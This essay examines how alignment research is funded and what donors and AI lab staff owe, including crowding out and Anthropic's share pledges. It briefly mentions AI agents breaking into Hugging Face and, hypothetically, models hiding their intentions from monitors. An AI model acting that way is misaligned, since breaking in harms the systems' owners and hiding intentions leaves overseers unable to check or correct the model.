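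Smaller grants can also be delayed. The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a fund that gives individuals and new projects $5,000 to $200,000 but may pay late because it is in a transitional period. By contrast, Manifund, an open funding platform, can make some grants within days because regrantors (people who give away other donors' money) decide independently.

The best evidence that the field can use more money is that Coefficient Giving expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", so that it can concentrate on its most important bets. It doesn't say how many proposals these are or what they would cost in total. Some may overlap, and others may depend on hiring the same few people. Still, another donor could ask to see the proposals and judge them independently, which would cost much less than searching for projects from scratch.

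These limits apply to a particular year. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing for an increase in donations, partly by building a supply chain for the mobile phones recipients need. Alignment donors could likewise pay for mentors, office space and grantmakers before the largest sums arrive.

### Should donors pay for what labs owe?

Crowding out happens when one funder's money leads another to spend less. Suppose a donor gives $100 million for research that a lab needs, and the lab cuts its own safety budget by $60 million and spends the savings on making its models more capable. Safety research grows by only $40 million, so each extra dollar of safety research cost the donor $2.50. The donor has also, in effect, given the lab $60 million for capabilities work.

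Nobody knows how large this effect is. It's zero if labs ignore what donors do, and a grant can even increase lab spending, for instance by producing a method so cheap and useful that labs feel obliged to adopt it. Donors should worry most about work that a lab has already planned or needs for its products, such as instruction-following training. Anthropic's reason for keeping safety research in-house suggests that this also includes some interpretability research.

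A donor's gift doesn't cancel what the lab owes. But a donor can reasonably fund useful work that would otherwise not happen, provided the terms don't let the lab profit from refusing to fund it. The donor could insist that the results be public, or require the lab to supply compute and model access in exchange.

Pooled funds are one way to give. The Alignment Project, run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has announced 60 grants and has £27 million in total support for alignment research. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, governments and philanthropists. Pooling lets someone outside the labs choose the projects. But a company can get a lot of credit for a contribution that is tiny next to its research budget, so each contributor's share should be public.

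Donors can do the most good with work that no lab would pay for. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist helped conduct an independent investigation. A lab has little reason to fund its critics, or research that might show that its main safety method doesn't work, that a rival should stop training, or how inspectors could verify an international agreement. Much theoretical work also doesn't improve any product, and it may be years before anyone knows whether it was useful. Some of this is safety research or policy work, not alignment research, but it makes it harder for labs to misrepresent what alignment research has achieved.

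Independence from the labs requires money that doesn't depend on them, which is hard to find. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson quoted by KSL, he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Charities may still have more to spend if Anthropic does well, though. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that the next wave of money for groups such as Redwood depends on AI companies' share listings. Anthropic has now listed, and OpenAI plans to do so in 2027.

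The conflict of interest is sharpest at the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI equity. A grant that led regulators to block OpenAI's next model could cost the foundation billions. To fund credible critics, it could give a large sum outright to an outside grantmaker and have no say in how the grantmaker spends it. Smaller donors can help by giving a watchdog several years of funding in advance, so that it doesn't have to worry about its next grant while writing a damaging report.

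Depending on one friendly donor is also a problem. A researcher who thinks Coefficient Giving's strategy is mistaken may hesitate to say so if Coefficient Giving pays most of the field's salaries. Wild Animal Initiative's director says that effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business showed how quickly a major donor's money can disappear. A new donor can therefore be valuable even with somewhat worse judgment.

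### Where independent money is scarcest

An extra dollar should achieve most where good researchers have nobody to pay them, and China may be the best example. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, while independent AI safety work in China "has basically no money". (The Western estimate is lower than Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2026, perhaps because grants take years to pay out.) ChinaTalk's author met talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full time, but there were few jobs for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes.

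China has 539 billionaires, worth $2.2 trillion together, but its charities received only about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies provided 77 percent of the Chinese total. Chinese donors mostly support established causes such as health and education.

The law encourages that caution. The Charity Law of 2016 requires charities to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision, and it puts charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The Overseas NGO Law, from the same year, requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. The public security authorities oversee this system. One researcher found that many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80 to 90 percent of their money from abroad to getting that share at home. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale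 foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risks.

The state pays for most of the safety work instead. Shanghai AI Lab produces about a tenth of the papers in a database of Chinese frontier safety research, but it also builds its own models. China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes launched in 2025 without its own budget or staff, as a network of people who already worked for other institutions. State funding can support a lot of good research, but it's much less likely to support a young researcher with an unpopular idea or a critic of national policy.

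The first million dollars might achieve much more in China than another million in San Francisco, if a donor could deliver it legally. A foreign donor could look for an approved university partner, or pay for Chinese researchers to study and attend workshops abroad. Either would need local legal advice, because a careless grant could put its recipients under suspicion. Chinese donors have a better opportunity. Around 10 percent of Chinese donations, roughly $2 billion a year, already goes to scientific research, which could include a university alignment group. The same reasoning applies to any country with capable researchers and few funders, and most of them have fewer legal barriers.

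### What should one donor give?

Suppose a donor has $2 billion and no tie to an AI company. In this invented example, alignment research could use $3 billion next year, and labs and other donors will provide $2 billion, which leaves a gap of $1 billion. The donor has 1 percent of the combined wealth of everyone who could reasonably help fill that gap. Three plausible rules for how much the donor should give lead to very different amounts.

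| Rule | Amount for next year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed share of wealth, here 5 percent | $100 million | It ignores what the field needs |
| Give until another dollar would do more good elsewhere | Up to $1 billion | It needs estimates that nobody has |
| Cover a fair share of the gap | $10 million | It leaves work unfunded when others don't pay |

A rule to give away a fixed share is easy to follow and hard to rationalise away. Many of the donors in Observer's survey have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's fortune. But the pledge doesn't specify a cause, and money given in 30 years won't help with AI systems that arrive in four. The rule is more useful for deciding how much to give in total than how much of that should go to alignment research.

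Matching returns across causes follows most directly from the duty to do good, but it can lead a small donor to give everything to one cause. Suppose that when the alignment field gets $1 billion a year, another dollar for it does twice as much good as a dollar for malaria nets, and that progress grows with the square root of spending. The two would then do equal good once the field gets $4 billion a year. A donor with $10 million barely affects that total, so under this rule they would give all of it to alignment until other donors had raised the total to $4 billion. But the factor of two is a guess, and a donor who put it below one would buy only nets. Comparing actual proposals is more reliable than starting from a figure for the whole field, though it still requires judgment about how much each proposal would lower the risk.

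The fair-share rule applies Murphy's view to donors. It makes little sense for a billionaire who could double a $10 million gift without noticing. It is more useful for dividing responsibility between large donors, who can also use it to calculate how much to demand from the OpenAI Foundation and the labs.

The most sensible approach is for donors to base their total giving on their wealth, then divide it among causes according to returns. A billionaire who finds alignment research the best use of money should fund good proposals well beyond a fair share, stopping when the next proposal looks worse than the best alternative. A fair share is a reasonable minimum for donors who made their fortunes from AI, because they owe part of their gains even if they would rather support another cause.

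A donor who expects transformative AI within about five years should plan to spend most of their alignment money in that time, starting with training and new organisations, which will take years to become useful. It makes sense to hold back some money for AI agents that may soon do far more research per dollar, as long as researchers can check their work. If good proposals run out in a given year, the donor should pay someone to find or create better ones before funding weaker ones.

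## What do founders and employees with shares owe?

People who work at a lab and own part of it get richer as its models sell, and they also help to build those models. They may owe something because they benefit and something more because they contribute to the danger, and meeting the first obligation doesn't remove the second. They can also contribute in more ways than outside donors, who can offer the field only money, because the lab needs their labour and sometimes listens to them. A founder who votes on what to train bears far more responsibility than an accountant whose early shares made her rich.

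### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged 80 percent of their shares in the company to philanthropy. Amodei first made the promise in an essay in January 2026, according to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*. He argued that people who get rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences. This is a version of the benefit argument, but it concerns lost jobs and inequality more than catastrophe. The founders haven't decided when or to whom they will give. Anthropic calls the pledges voluntary and revocable in its prospectus, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports.

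Press reports value the same promise very differently because the share price keeps changing. The founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, and 80 percent of that is about 1.35 billion.

| Share price | When it applied | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| $25.91 | Funding round, February 2026 | $35 billion |
| $83 | Offer price, November 18 | $112 billion |
| About $97 | Close of the first day's trading, November 19 | $131 billion |
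| $106.45 | Close on November 30 | $144 billion |
| $111.50 | First trade, November 19 | $151 billion |

In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated $37.8 billion, using the February valuation and a slightly larger stake for each founder. KSL reports $112 billion, which is based on the offer price, and World Journal's figure of about $150 billion is consistent with the price at the opening trade.

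Charities would probably get less than any of the later figures if the founders gave everything at once. The pledged shares outnumber the 980 million that investors bought in the flotation, so selling them quickly would push the price down. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the stock fell as much as 10 percent in premarket trading on its second day. Investors feared that insiders would sell, though other AI stocks were falling that morning too.

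A founder who keeps the promise will still have about $4 billion at the offer price, so under Singer's strong principle they would owe much more than 80 percent. The benefit argument is easier to satisfy, and few people would call 80 percent of the gain an unfair portion. But the argument also requires the money to help the people at risk, and the pledge doesn't guarantee that.

### What the staff have pledged

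About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its scheme for matching donations, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. When an employee gives vested shares (those they fully own) to charity, the company can add non-voting shares. The match is one share for each share given if the employee's offer letter is dated May 17, 2024 or later, according to terms quoted in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. For longer-serving staff the match is three shares, so charity receives 4,000 shares when an early employee gives 1,000.

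UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026. At about $95 a share, the reserved shares are worth roughly $53 billion. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion.

The reserve alone doesn't determine that second figure, because the match rate depends on who made the pledges. The 550 million reserved shares would imply 183 million pledged shares, worth about $17 billion, if every pledge were matched three-to-one, or 550 million, worth $52 billion, if every pledge were matched one-to-one. The $23 billion estimate corresponds to about 242 million shares. That fits the reserve if early staff made nearly two thirds of the pledges by value, which is plausible because they got their stock when it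 was cheap.

Anthropic's staff have already given away a lot of stock before a flotation. Protos reports that the company recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that staff gave away in August, and settled it in October with about 28 million of its own shares. Depending on the mix of matching rates, staff had given between 9 million and 28 million shares, worth about $670 million to $2 billion at the board's valuation at the end of September.

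The founders' pledges, the staff's pledges, the match and the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund add up to about 18 percent of the company. That is close to the "roughly 20%" that Anthropic says will serve the public good.

### Where the money may go, and when

Staff choose their own charities, and neither the founders' pledges nor the matching scheme reserves anything for alignment research. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that groups associated with effective altruism and AI safety research will get much of the staff's money. Other philanthropies, including some that help wild animals, are also talking to potential donors at the labs, according to Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. According to KSL, the US Treasury Secretary said that at least one founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

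Giving a tenth of the founders' pledge to outside alignment research over five years would provide about $2.2 billion a year at the offer price. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026, and the field probably couldn't use that much straight away. Founders also have a particular reason to avoid paying for research that Anthropic needs for its own models, because as shareholders they would profit if the company then spent less.

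Many employees can't move most of their shares before spring 2027. IBTimes UK reports that staff could transfer up to 10 percent of the stock covered by the sale restrictions on the first trading day, and can transfer another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. The founders can transfer up to 29 percent by mid-May 2027 and generally can't transfer the rest until about November, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. So they couldn't complete an 80 percent gift within the next ten months.

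These restrictions don't stop anyone from making a binding promise now, which would let research groups start hiring. The founders also have some cash. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that existing holders sold 23.65 million shares in the flotation. That is exactly the number the seven founders had planned to sell between them, so each presumably received about $280 million before tax, or almost $2 billion in total. No lock-up applies to that money.

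OpenAI's staff have had fewer chances to give. The company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 but didn't let staff donate shares again until November 2025, about 18 months late, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). Staff then had only a short window to choose amounts and recipients. The shares grew in value during the delay, but a research group that needed money in 2024 couldn't spend that growth. Staff at Google and Meta hold shares that have traded publicly for years, and Mint reports that large technology companies typically stop staff from selling only during blackout periods. Employees there therefore have a weaker excuse for putting off a gift.

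### Changing jobs

Experienced people are scarcer than money in alignment research, so some employees can contribute most by working on it themselves. Suppose an engineer with $5 million in shares gives away $1 million, enough to pay for one researcher and their compute for a year. If she moves to alignment research herself and is good at it, the field gains a researcher for as long as she stays, and the capability team loses her. She can also still give money.

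The gain is smaller if the lab quickly replaces her, or if she is much better at building training systems than at studying models. Anthropic's decision in November to move more than 100 people to safety work partly avoids the first problem, because a company that moves whole groups can choose not to fill their old jobs. An engineer who volunteers for such a move might achieve more than one who transfers alone.

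### Pressing the employer to spend more

Staff can also try to change how the lab divides its compute, and they have forced a lab's leaders to retreat before. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees brought him back within five days. The employees had a financial reason to want him back, because they owned valuable shares and his dismissal threatened the company's valuation of more than $80 billion. The same shares could make them reluctant to demand a costly safety programme.

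In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's Pachocki among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately, and none of the demands Nolan reports concern safety budgets. Signing was also fairly safe for Anthropic employees, since their chief executive had signed too.

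A more direct demand would be that the employer publish its safety share and raise it. Doubling Anthropic's safety compute would cost about $710 million a year, based on the earlier rough estimate for the first half of 2026. Staff could raise that sum from their pledged shares, but donating it to an outside group wouldn't give that group access to unreleased models.

Anthropic employees other than the founders also get a special class of stock that carries votes on limited matters and no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, these votes are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity. Pledging therefore gives an employee some extra influence, though not over ordinary decisions such as the safety budget.

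Speaking publicly is harder. Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that current employees rarely discuss extinction in interviews, mostly because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. Wealth should make speaking easier, because someone who could live on her shares risks much less by annoying her manager than someone with a mortgage and no savings.

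### Resigning

Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. His reason fits the risk-creation argument, since he stopped contributing to something he believed was dangerous. How much his resignation slows AI progress depends on how easily Google can replace him.

Resigning can also warn the public. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, before his equity vested according to NDTV, and said that AI could kill all humans. The newsletter thezvi called his departure a tipping point in politicians' interest in AI risk, and quoted the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had grown as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Shor still ranked it only 22nd of 39 issues. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed many people, so nobody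 can say how much of the change Coxon caused. But giving up money made him more believable, because critics who call warnings from the labs marketing have trouble explaining why someone would give up so much money to make one.

Employees who leave can give up a great deal of money. IBTimes UK reports that at the end of June, Anthropic had $23.7 billion of stock awards still to record as an expense. That averages about $4.5 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The amounts vary widely, and an employee with little vested stock has a real reason to hesitate. But keeping unvested shares is a weak excuse for someone who is already a multimillionaire to continue work that she believes endangers everyone.

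Safety researchers face a harder choice, since resigning may leave the models less safe. They can continue their work at another developer, as Jan Leike did in 2024 when he left OpenAI over its treatment of safety and joined Anthropic.

### Can a large gift justify capability work?

Suppose an engineer on a capability team is due $4 million in stock and promises all of it to outside alignment research. A one-to-one match turns this into $8 million. If she quits, the lab will hire someone almost as good who keeps the money. The lab will release its next model at about the same time either way, but if she stays, the field can pay eight researchers for a year. The people at risk would probably want her to stay. Berkey's more permissive view of offsetting gives some support for staying.

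The other answer is that the lab offers her $4 million in stock because people with her skills are hard to find, so the more she can donate, the less plausible it is that a replacement would do equally well. The argument that she is replaceable also fails if a whole team adopts it. The lab might be able to replace any one of 40 engineers, but it couldn't quickly replace all 40, and if they all stay because each is replaceable, the model arrives on schedule. Barry and Cullity would add that she gets no credit for preventing a wrong that her replacement would have committed.

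The gift may also come too late. She can't transfer most of the stock for months, and the research it funds may take years, but the model she is working on could be finished by spring.

The second answer seems right for anyone whose work is important to the lab. If the lab has made its next model safe enough that it can justify the remaining risk to the people exposed, she is free to work on it whether or not she gives anything, though she still owes part of what she gains. If the model isn't safe enough, $8 million of research doesn't protect anyone from it. The first answer is more persuasive for staff who are easy to replace and add little to the danger, but they usually have less stock to give.

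The excuse is even weaker for founders, because nobody else would automatically cast their votes. If a founder gives $16 billion to charity and then votes to train a model that endangers everyone, the donation does a great deal of good, but the founder still owes everyone a safer decision.

### When the donor owns the company under study

Alignment researchers sometimes find things that hurt the companies they study. Suppose a founder holds $20 billion in Anthropic stock and gives $5 million to a group that tests the company's models. The group discovers that the models can hide their intentions from monitors, and the share price falls 5 percent. The founder's holding drops by $1 billion, 200 times the grant.

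The 80 percent pledge reduces the selfish part of this conflict, because the founder personally loses only $200 million and his charities lose the other $800 million. But even an unselfish founder has a reason to dislike the finding, because it leaves less for malaria nets. A charity that has planned its budget around the gift has the same reason. Even if neither makes any threats, the research group may choose a topic less likely to upset its donor.

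Employees who give have smaller conflicts of interest, but there are many such employees, and the restrictions on selling could create new conflicts. After the early windows, most Anthropic staff must sell under plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, with a 60-day wait for many of them. This stops an employee from rushing to sell after seeing a worrying test result, but someone with a sale due next month earns more if the result stays secret until then.

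Anthropic seems aware that money can distort its staff's judgment. According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission, and the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question offers little protection, because a candidate can easily give the right answer in an interview.

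Selling the shares works better. Founders don't need to keep most of their stock to protect the mission. Mint reports that each can sell or give away 98 percent of what they held at the flotation and still keep a vote in the body that controls the company. Once the restrictions end, they could sell steadily and hold the proceeds in ordinary investments until they give the money away. Moving the shares into a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, removes the personal profit, but if the nonprofit keeps the shares, its budget still depends on Anthropic.

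Until founders can sell, they should not choose which researchers study their own company. As with the OpenAI Foundation, an independent grantmaker could choose instead, and founders could fix the sum in dollars so that a fall in the share price doesn't shrink it. A donor-advised fund (an account from which the donor recommends grants) wouldn't be enough by itself, because the founder would still suggest the recipients. Grantees should publish who pays them and how much of that donor's wealth is in the companies they study. They should also be wary of money to investigate a donor's rival, since a founder of Anthropic could profit from a damaging report about OpenAI, even if it was accurate.
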